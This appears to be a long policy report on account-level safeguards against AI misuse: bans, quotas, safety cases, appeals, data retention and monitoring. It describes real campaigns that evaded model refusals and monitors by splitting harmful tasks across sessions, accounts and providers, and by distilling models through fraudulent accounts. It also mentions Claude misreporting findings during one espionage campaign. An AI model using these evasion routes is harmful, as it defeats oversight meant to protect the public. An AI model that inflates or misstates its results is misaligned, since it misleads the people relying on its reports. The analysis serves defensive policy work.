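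Critics object that someone using a more capable model might need only a few requests, which is a problem for quotas too. If q is 5%, the chance of catching someone who needs 30 requests is 79%, but for someone who needs five it is 23%. Such a model would also attract governments, which have little use for one that only matches the experts they already employ. Defenders have replied that AI may have transformed the world by the time this becomes a problem, and that people could review every request to a narrow tool, such as one that designs viruses.

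The first reply now looks weaker. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Reviewing every request is still possible for a specialised tool with few users, but not for a general chatbot.

### Turning delay into risk

A provider that relies on bans needs to know whether the delay they cause is long enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example is for an imaginary developer, so it contains a method but no results from a real service. The threat is a novice with less than $30,000 who would need more than two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm.

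The developer measures the delay in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need.
2. A red team, people whose job is to break the safeguards, tries to get useful answers. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the model without safeguards.
3. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. It does not ban anyone, since constant bans would leave less time for finding weaknesses. Instead, it tells members when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty.
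4. A second red team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot use.

The replacement cost a is therefore a length of time here, not a sum of money. The next calculation assumes that safeguards delay a novice without changing what he learns:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here r is the number of requests fulfilled so far, and Q is how many a novice would make per day if the model had no safeguards. E(r) is the extra time spent evading the safeguards. The functions p_pre and p_post give the chance of success after a given time, without and with safeguards. The yearly risk is then

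R = nD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where n is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from each success, and f(t) the distribution of how long people keep trying. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the AI model gives the risk that the model adds.

Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day. Without safeguards, he gets them in 20 days and then has a 10% chance of success. Ten such people try each year, of whom eight would give up after 30 days and two after 90. All ten get their answers before then, so one succeeds each year on average.

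Now suppose replacing a banned account takes three days. If accounts last three requests, the novice loses 20 of them, which adds 60 days and delays success to day 80. Only the two most persistent of the ten people are still trying by then, so the average falls to 0.2 successes a year. If accounts last 60 requests, the novice loses at most one and finishes by day 23, when all ten are still trying, so the average stays at one success a year, the same as with no bans.

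Clymer and colleagues also say that the developer should release the model only if its estimated risk is below the threshold, and should keep the red team working after release. If the estimates show risk heading above the threshold, the developer would have one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

A simulation tested whether a month is short enough by modelling the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. Risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices who had just gained full access still needed time to use it. However, the month is an arbitrary choice, and the three-month result depends on example inputs. If the harm took only a few days to carry out, the developer would respond too late.

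Most of the inputs are expert estimates: how many people will try, how long they will persist, how much damage a success would do, and how likely success is without AI. Experts also estimate p_pre and Q, using tests of the model's abilities. The main direct measurement is how long the red teams take. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more useful than no model.

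The method lets red-teamers break a request into parts, combine answers from any number of conversations and use other AI models. But the developer hires them for their skill at evading safeguards, and nothing in the method checks that they try splitting. If they spend their time on jailbreaks, the developer will overestimate the delay for an attacker who splits the task. One safeguard, retraining the model on jailbreaks that classifiers catch or people report, would also do little against splitting, because harmless pieces contain no jailbreaks to train on. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests.

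### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The number rose to 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These totals include people who signed up from unsupported countries or broke other terms, so they don't measure how many users were dangerous.

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. In the following six months, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11%. The rate rose either because the company made more mistakes or because its reviewers became more willing to correct them.

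The 42,000 overturned bans probably undercount the wrongful ones, since some people will have given up or opened another account. If 11% of all 11.4 million bans were wrong, about 1.2 million would be wrongful, but that is probably too high because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

Banned users of Anthropic's individual plans can still log in to appeal, delete their account or export their data, though Anthropic may limit the export. OpenAI sends banned users a notice with the reason and a link for appeals. In practice the notice may not help much. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a 2026 forum post, a developer in Kazakhstan describes losing access without warning, then losing an appeal in less than a day without learning which rule he had broken. A Google customer posting in *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)* appealed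 in early March and was still waiting in late April. Both posts give only the user's side, and nobody has confirmed them.

Appeals are especially difficult when the suspicion comes from a pattern of requests. If the provider explains which requests it combined, attackers learn how the monitor works, but without that explanation a wrongly suspected user doesn't know what he has to disprove.

Milder responses reduce the damage from such mistakes but not their number. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks not obviously related to cybersecurity. A biology student working on vaccines might tolerate that once or twice, then move to a competitor that interrupts her less, which gives every provider a commercial reason to loosen its rules. One suggestion is to treat students as testers, with short suspensions, refunds for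 those who expose a flaw and prizes for finding the most serious flaws.

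## Documented campaigns spread over many sessions and accounts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Some of these people split their work across sessions or accounts, much as researchers did in the experiments. Most of them sent thousands or millions of requests, which gave the provider far more to notice than a task split into a dozen requests would.

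### An espionage campaign against thirty organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

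The group had built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. The program tracked each attack's progress and combined the results of different sessions, so no instance of Claude had to be given the overall aim. Brown and colleagues later tested a similar arrangement in their distributed attack.

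Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. Claude also made the group's work harder by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

At its busiest, the group sent several requests a second. That is too fast for a person typing but normal for business software, so a rate limit loose enough for such software would not have stopped the group. Anthropic says "the sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection, so activity over time seems to have mattered more than any single request.

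Anthropic did not disclose when the campaign began or how many accounts it used, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took. After first detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it identified them. Anthropic has since improved its cybersecurity classifiers and begun developing new ways to investigate attacks distributed like this one.

The method has also spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals and a lone political activist running similar operations, some of them using publicly available software.

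### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

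Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which an ordinary customer could reach in a few months. Even with a quota of 50 requests a day per account, the accounts could have collected all 16 million in two weeks.

The average combines companies with very different volumes. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges on each. The average also doesn't show how long each account lasted or how many unrelated requests it carried for the reseller's other customers.

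Anthropic's September 2026 report gives enough detail to compare daily rates. The last column of the table shows exchanges per account per day. The Zhipu figure is based on the assumption that all the exchanges came from the 273 accounts.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
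| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A quota of 50 requests a day would have cut off most of Alibaba's and Zhipu's traffic on these accounts, but Xiaomi's and Moonshot's accounts averaged well below that. Moonshot's requests were also hard to recognise by their content because they came from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Moonshot forwarded their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

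Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic could not have prevented that by limiting or banning SenseTime's own accounts.

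Anthropic exposed the February campaigns mainly through links between accounts. It found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and it traced them to particular researchers through request metadata. Metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published product plans.

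Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic could observe the copying but detected it too late to prevent most of it, and MiniMax obtained more than 13 million exchanges.

Google says it recognised a copying campaign of more than 100,000 prompts in real time and protected the internal reasoning that the attackers wanted.

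### Why bulk copying is easier to spot than a short split task

A company copying a model needs many answers of the same kind. The example prompt that Anthropic published asks for careful data analysis and looks harmless on its own. The campaign was noticeable because variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Few ordinary users do anything similar, so a monitor that groups requests by content has few benign requests to confuse with the attack. The pieces of a split task, by contrast, may have little in common, and ordinary users may also request each of them.

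The volume also gives the provider many chances to detect the campaign. If a monitor flagged only one in 10,000 of an attacker's requests, sixteen million exchanges would produce about 1,600 flags, and investigators could trace any of them to a payment card or network address. A task with twelve requests would have about a 1 in 830 chance of producing a flag.

Late detection is also more useful against copying than against split tasks. A company that loses access halfway through copying has only half the answers it wanted. Someone who has received the last piece of a split task no longer needs the account, so closing it then has little effect.

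This difference may shrink, because Anthropic's own experiments found that copying can produce large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

### Split work on a smaller scale

An Iranian operator used free Claude accounts under 16 separate organisations to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. According to Anthropic, its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator broke the projects into harmless web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic did not disclose how it connected the accounts or how long it took to find them. It probably did not match payment cards, because free accounts don't have them.

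OpenAI found an even more finely divided project in 2025. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* describes Russian-speaking developers who improved a piece of Windows malware in small steps, using a new temporary account for each session. This is close to the case that Sun and colleagues analysed, in which every piece comes from a new identity. But OpenAI connected these accounts, so they must have shared some feature that the attacker in the proof avoids. It may have been the code, since the sessions all worked on the same program.

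Useful evidence sometimes comes from outside the service. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking users who asked for help with malware one step at a time after the model blocked their direct requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connects such users to criminal groups because they posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. Another OpenAI *Cyber Operation* case study (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

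In at least one campaign, usage limits seem mainly to have led the operator to open more accounts. A person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, switching between them to get around limits and avoid detection. A program requested the material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is about 100 batches, or only three or four per account. After banning the accounts, Anthropic built detectors for this pattern of behaviour, which should also help it recognise new accounts.

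Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the same tactic on a larger scale. State-backed and criminal groups combine accounts from several providers and automate registration, which lets them get past usage limits and reduces the effect of each ban.

Account records could have revealed more in two of Anthropic's other cases. In one, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and write price enquiries for goods with military uses. Each request looked ordinary, but the manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the work as a way around European trade controls. A monitor that read the briefings together with the enquiries would have had good evidence of what the manager was doing.

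The other case involved a group in northern Yemen that was developing guidance software for rockets and missiles. It split the work over many sessions so that no single session showed the full purpose. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. Within hours of test-firing a rocket, the group returned to Claude to work out why the test had apparently failed. By the time of the ban, it had built simulation software that could run without Claude.

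Account records are less reliable when an attacker uses someone else's account. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to attack European political parties, media organisations and their suppliers for a month. He targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. His requests blended in with those of the keys' owners, so records kept by customer or by key would have combined legitimate work with the attack, and an identity check would have pointed to the customer.

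### An hour of questions before the Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people. Six days later, police announced that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack.

According to Fortune (2025), he asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Target shooters and people planning a celebration might ask similar questions. But at least one question was closer to his purpose. Hoodline's *Vegas Cybertruck Blast Outside Trump Hotel Puts Heat on AI* (2026) reports that he also asked whether a gunshot could ignite a device.

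The reports quote only a few of the attacker's questions, but Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* describes a long list, asked over about an hour. He asked them the day before he rented the truck, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. A practical rate limit or quota would not have stopped an hour of questions. A monitor that read the questions together might have flagged them in time for someone to act, but it would have had to avoid flagging people who wanted the same products for lawful reasons.

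It is unclear how much ChatGPT helped him. The News International's *Suspect used ChatGPT in Cybertruck blast in Las Vegas* quotes OpenAI as saying that the answers contained information already available online, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. If so, ChatGPT probably helped him only a little, because he could have searched for the same facts. But Tom's Hardware reports that some answers were crucial to the plan.

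The case returned to the news in February 2026, during a debate about whether AI companies have a duty to warn police when someone asks how to carry out violence. Hoodline cites reporting that OpenAI gave investigators the chat logs after the explosion.

### Warnings between companies

An attacker who uses several providers leaves each with only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (October 2025) reported that a group OpenAI had already stopped was the one Anthropic had recently described. Each company had caught the group on its own service.

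A dating scam uncovered in April 2026 divided its work between models. Claude wrote about 2.4 million messages in two weeks for invented people on more than 20 dating apps. A model from another company suggested replies for paid workers, and a third made profile pictures. Anthropic found that no single conversation showed the deception or how the apps made money from it. Anthropic passed the relevant details to the other providers so they could act against the scam too.

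Providers mostly share technical indicators, such as web addresses, account names and signs of common infrastructure. They also exchange tips, as when OpenAI told Anthropic about someone in Kenya who had returned to its service after an earlier ban. Anthropic investigated and removed an account that was producing political posts in batches of exactly 50, designed to look like spontaneous public opinion. This is a rare published example of one provider's warning leading directly to another's ban. The campaign had not reached any real audience, so the ban probably prevented little harm.

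Sharing findings was less effective against a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous, and the investigation that followed uncovered the platform. Its developers had arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the connections, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and the authorities. The operator regained access within days and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

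These exchanges also work only if at least one provider notices something suspicious. If the father asked one company about the curtain and another about the lighting, neither would have a reason to warn the other. They could find the connection only by sharing ordinary customers' requests, which would be much more intrusive than sharing a phishing page's web address.

### Which campaigns become public

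Nearly all of these cases became public because a provider detected them and chose to describe them. Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Providers also have an interest in how the public sees their work. When Google announced that it had stopped the copying of Gemini, Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) pointed out that such self-assessments cast the company as both victim and hero. Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls it already supported.

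The reports may still be accurate, but outsiders have trouble checking them. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign includes no technical indicators that other security researchers could look for. Its September 2026 report provides them for many cases, and outside evidence supports some of the findings. For example, a 2023 investigation by journalists described a surveillance product much like one that Anthropic later found a customer building.

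Large campaigns are also more likely to be detected. Suppose 100 people each carry out a split task with twelve requests, while ten groups each send 10,000 requests. If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of catching each request, it will probably catch all ten groups but only about one of the 100 people. The provider would then report ten large campaigns and one small one, although small ones were ten times as common.

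A provider can reduce this bias by searching its records without waiting for an alarm. Anthropic did this for 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. The search still missed any researchers whose accounts Anthropic could not connect to those institutions.

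The Las Vegas questions, by contrast, became public because police investigated an explosion. A short split task would probably not appear in any of these reports if it never led to a visible crime or if police never identified its author.

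## Traffic that a provider cannot see or may not keep

Providers reconstructed the campaigns in the previous section from records they had kept. For much of the traffic to strong models, the record covers only a few weeks, another company holds it, or nobody keeps one.

### How long providers keep prompts

The usual retention period is 30 days. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs longer only if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days when they involve what it calls Covered Models, whose abilities it considers risky enough to need extra safeguards. Its *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For other models on its API, Anthropic does not keep the content of conversations by default unless a feature needs it, according to its *API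 and data retention*.

Anthropic keeps the text of flagged conversations for up to two years and the safety classifiers' scores for up to seven. Chat applications also store ordinary conversations so that users can return to them. On Claude's business plans, Anthropic removes a conversation from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it.

A 30-day record is long enough for most of the attacks in the research, which finish in minutes or hours. It is much less useful against someone patient. If the father asked one question every two weeks, the provider would never hold more than three of his questions at once.

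Suppose a task has n pieces, the provider deletes text after W days, and a monitor flags anyone whose record contains m pieces. An attacker can collect m − 1 pieces without a flag, but then has to wait for the provider to delete them before collecting more. The whole task takes about

W × (⌈n / (m − 1)⌉ − 1)

days. The table applies this to a task with twelve pieces.

| Pieces that trigger a flag | Delay with a 30-day record | Delay with a one-year record |
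|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 month | 1 year |
| 6 | 2 months | 2 years |
| 3 | 5 months | 5 years |

Keeping text for longer helps most when the monitor can recognise a task from a few pieces. If it takes nine of a task's twelve pieces, keeping text for 30 days delays a patient attacker by only a month.

A provider could also delete the text and keep a smaller record. With an inventory like the one in *Magnet*, it could erase the father's questions after a month and keep a record for years that he had learned about curtains and folding frames. But if experts later added a new project to the list, the provider could not check the deleted conversations for parts of that project. A reviewer also could not tell whether an old entry was a mistake.

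### Customers whose text the provider does not keep

Many banks, hospitals and law firms will not let a supplier store what their employees write. OpenAI and Anthropic offer them zero data retention, a contract under which the provider deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has processed them. Customers need the provider's approval, and the contracts have exceptions.

Even under a zero-retention contract, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and if they flag a session, it may keep the text for up to two years. Its contract also doesn't cover features that require storage, such as batch jobs, which stay on its servers for 29 days. Neither company offers zero retention on its consumer plans.

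The provider can still count a zero-retention customer's requests and the flags on them, so it can enforce a rate limit or ban an account after three flags. Split tasks usually get past these controls. Catching them requires a monitor that rereads old requests, which the provider cannot run under zero retention.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models was meant to close this gap, but business customers objected. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that companies in regulated industries could not adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Less than three months after introducing the rule, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for internal work until a replacement was ready. In the meantime, it had no stored text from those customers to search for split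 tasks.

The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, reached public beta in November 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, and can encrypt them with its own keys.
2. Anthropic's software reads a rolling window of this traffic and looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
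3. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert for the customer. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the alert contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security staff look at the stored conversations and decide what to do.

OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also leaves the text with the customer or encrypts it with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to restrict the customer. OpenAI began introducing the system on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

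Both systems restore the memory that zero retention removed, but they leave the investigation to the customer. This works well if the attacker is an employee or someone using a stolen key, because the company wants to catch them and knows what its staff should be doing. But if the customer is a front for the attacker, the alert and the evidence go to the person under suspicion. OpenAI would know that there had been an alert, but it could not read the conversations to check whether the alert was right.

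Separate storage also works better for searches within one company than across several. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that detection requires correlating data "across time and accounts". If an attacker used accounts at two customers, the software would have to compare conversations that the two companies store separately to keep them confidential.

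### Thousands of people behind one account

Suppose the tutoring service has 5,000 pupils sharing one account. A quota of 50 requests a day for the account would give each pupil one question every 100 days, so no provider could impose it. Banning the account would cut off all 5,000 pupils because of one pupil's misuse. If each pupil asks ten questions a day, a twelve-question task spread over a month is hidden among 1.5 million other questions.

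Anthropic offers user profiles in addition to the labels that let a provider tell pupils apart. These profiles hold information about a business's end customers but no prompts or answers. Anthropic keeps a profile until the business deletes it, so under a zero-retention contract it could know that a pupil exists without having a record of what the pupil asked.

A label is only as reliable as the business's own registration. If the tutoring service accepts any email address, a pupil with three addresses gets three labels, each with a separate history. The provider can match a person's labels across two businesses, such as the tutoring service and a recipe website, only if both scramble her email address in the same way. Matching labels help a monitor, but most people who ask for recipes would not expect to be followed from one business to another.

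A company can buy access to Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company handles the data and keeps any text that must be retained in its own systems. Pogorelec reports that the cloud company also runs the new safeguards there. Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models worked similarly in early 2025, when Singh (2025) wrote in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that Microsoft stored prompts for up to 30 days where OpenAI could not access them.

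An attacker who split a task between an account at Anthropic and another at Amazon would therefore leave part of the record with each company, although the same model answered every request. Even an excellent monitor at either company could check only the requests sent to that company.

### Tasks spread over several companies

Using models from different companies divides the record in the same way, and if one model refuses a piece, another may supply it. Suppose a task has six pieces and each model answers a given piece with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. An attacker would get all six pieces 26% of the time with one model and 95% of the time with three.

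The gain should be smaller with real models, which probably don't refuse independently because their developers worry about the same subjects. Nobody seems to have measured this gain for split tasks. *Magnet* kept each attack within one family of models and left open whether choosing the weakest model for every piece would work better. Its success rate of 37.4% may therefore understate what an attacker with several subscriptions could do.

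The same experiments suggest a partial remedy. Magnet used a single service, GitHub Copilot, to reach all nine models, which came from three companies. The operator of such a service can see requests to every model it offers, so it could keep the joint record that the three model companies lack. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses earlier proposals to make companies that rent out computing power keep records and enforce rules. Those proposals were designed for large training runs, with a few identifiable customers and jobs that last for weeks. A service that answers questions handles a large number of small requests, many written by software. An attacker could also avoid the shared service by opening an account with each company directly.

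### Models that need no account

When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no provider records or counts the requests, and there is no account to close. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but Ansari notes that a user can remove such built-in controls by fine-tuning.

Account-level controls therefore protect a capability only until an open-weight model has it too. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity in October.

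If a control delays an attacker by d days and open-weight models catch up in g days, the attacker loses at most

min(d, g)

days, because he can stop using the provider and download a model instead. A quota of 50 requests a day spreads a 5,000-request task over 100 days on one account. With a gap of three months, someone who made no requests at all and simply waited could start at about day 90, with no quota. A stricter quota would add nothing against him. In cybersecurity, where the gap is around 200 days, a quota could be twice as strict before it stopped mattering.

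The same limit applies to bans and identity checks. A person who fails OpenAI's checks today can expect an equally capable model to be available without an ID check by next spring or summer. Controls are most useful on the newest models and become less useful each month, so a provider gains little by keeping tight caps on a model that open-weight models have already surpassed. Strong open-weight models also reduce the misuse uplift from splitting a task, as the tests with Qwen3-235B showed.

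Raschka's three-month estimate may be too short for the most dangerous capabilities. It is an average over general benchmarks, and a model can match a rival on those while knowing less about viruses, particularly if its developer removed such material from the training data. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware. Many people would rent it, so they would need an account and a payment card, and the rental company could check who they are. But a company that only rents out machines may never see the prompts.

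How much the delay helps also depends on what defenders do with it. In six months, they can find and repair many software flaws before attackers have a free model that can exploit them. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous does not go out of date in the same way, so a few months help only if someone uses them to improve vaccines, detection or the screening of DNA orders.

### The case against longer records

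A provider could close some of these gaps by storing everything for years and comparing all its customers' requests, but most of what it stored would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, the provider keeps 9,999 harmless histories for each attacker's history. Those harmless histories can include details of people's illnesses, debts, legal problems and unpublished work.

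Hackers may also steal stored conversations, and courts may demand them. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI did not store their data.

Comparing accounts can also reveal connections that people have reasons to hide. Someone may keep one account for work and another for questions about leaving a violent partner. Linking the accounts to look for split tasks would also reveal who is asking about the partner. Ansari observes that the law on monitoring individual requests is less developed than the technology, so users have little to rely on except the provider's own rules.

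Apart from leaving storage to the customer, providers can reduce these drawbacks in three main ways: studying conversations in aggregate, keeping only flagged traffic, or processing the text on secure hardware.

**Aggregate analysis.** Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns in conversations without showing staff the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model summarises each conversation and is told to leave out private details. The system turns the summaries into vectors and groups similar ones, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another check removes descriptions that could identify someone. Staff can see that many people are asking about a topic, such as small curtains, but not who they are.

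Clio revealed a coordinated network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. To act on such a finding, Anthropic has to know which accounts were involved, so it allows a small number of authorised staff to trace safety results back to accounts. For those results, users lose the anonymity that the rest of the system provides.

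Clio would probably not detect the father's task. It would sort his questions into separate groups about curtains, carpentry, lighting, sewing and children, along with other people's questions. If Clio did put his five questions in a group of their own, it would discard that group, because it protects individuals by dropping groups with too few users.

**Keeping only flagged traffic.** A provider can delete most conversations quickly and keep the few that a classifier flags as suspicious, much as Anthropic does. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, the provider keeps 5,000 of every ten million, and the rest can't leak once they are deleted.

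Classifiers do not flag most of the requests in a split task. In DecompBench, the flag rate for the pieces is 3%. If flags are independent and the provider keeps only flagged requests, a task with twelve pieces has about a 5% chance of leaving two or more in the record. A monitor cannot recognise a plan from one piece, so in about 19 cases out of 20 the provider would have deleted the evidence before anyone looked for it.

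In principle, secure hardware could let a provider detect split tasks across accounts without letting employees browse conversations. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. The processor also signs a fingerprint of the program, so a customer can check which program is running before sending data. A provider could run a stateful monitor in this sealed area, with an encrypted history that only the monitor can open. The monitor could compare requests from thousands of companies and release only alerts.

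Customers would have to trust that the program does only what the provider promises. If the provider published the code to reassure them, attackers could study it too. An independent auditor could inspect the code in private, but then everyone would have to trust the auditor. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from processors of this kind.

False alarms would be a bigger obstacle. When attacks are rare, nearly all of a cross-account monitor's flags are wrong. On an ordinary system, a reviewer can read the conversations and clear the false flags. If nobody at the provider may read them, the provider has to act on unchecked flags, ignore them, or ask customers to investigate. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the design of OpenAI's system is feasible but its findings are hard to verify.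 A large bank has a security team that can investigate, but the father doesn't, and he would have to show the provider his own questions to prove that he was only building a puppet theatre.
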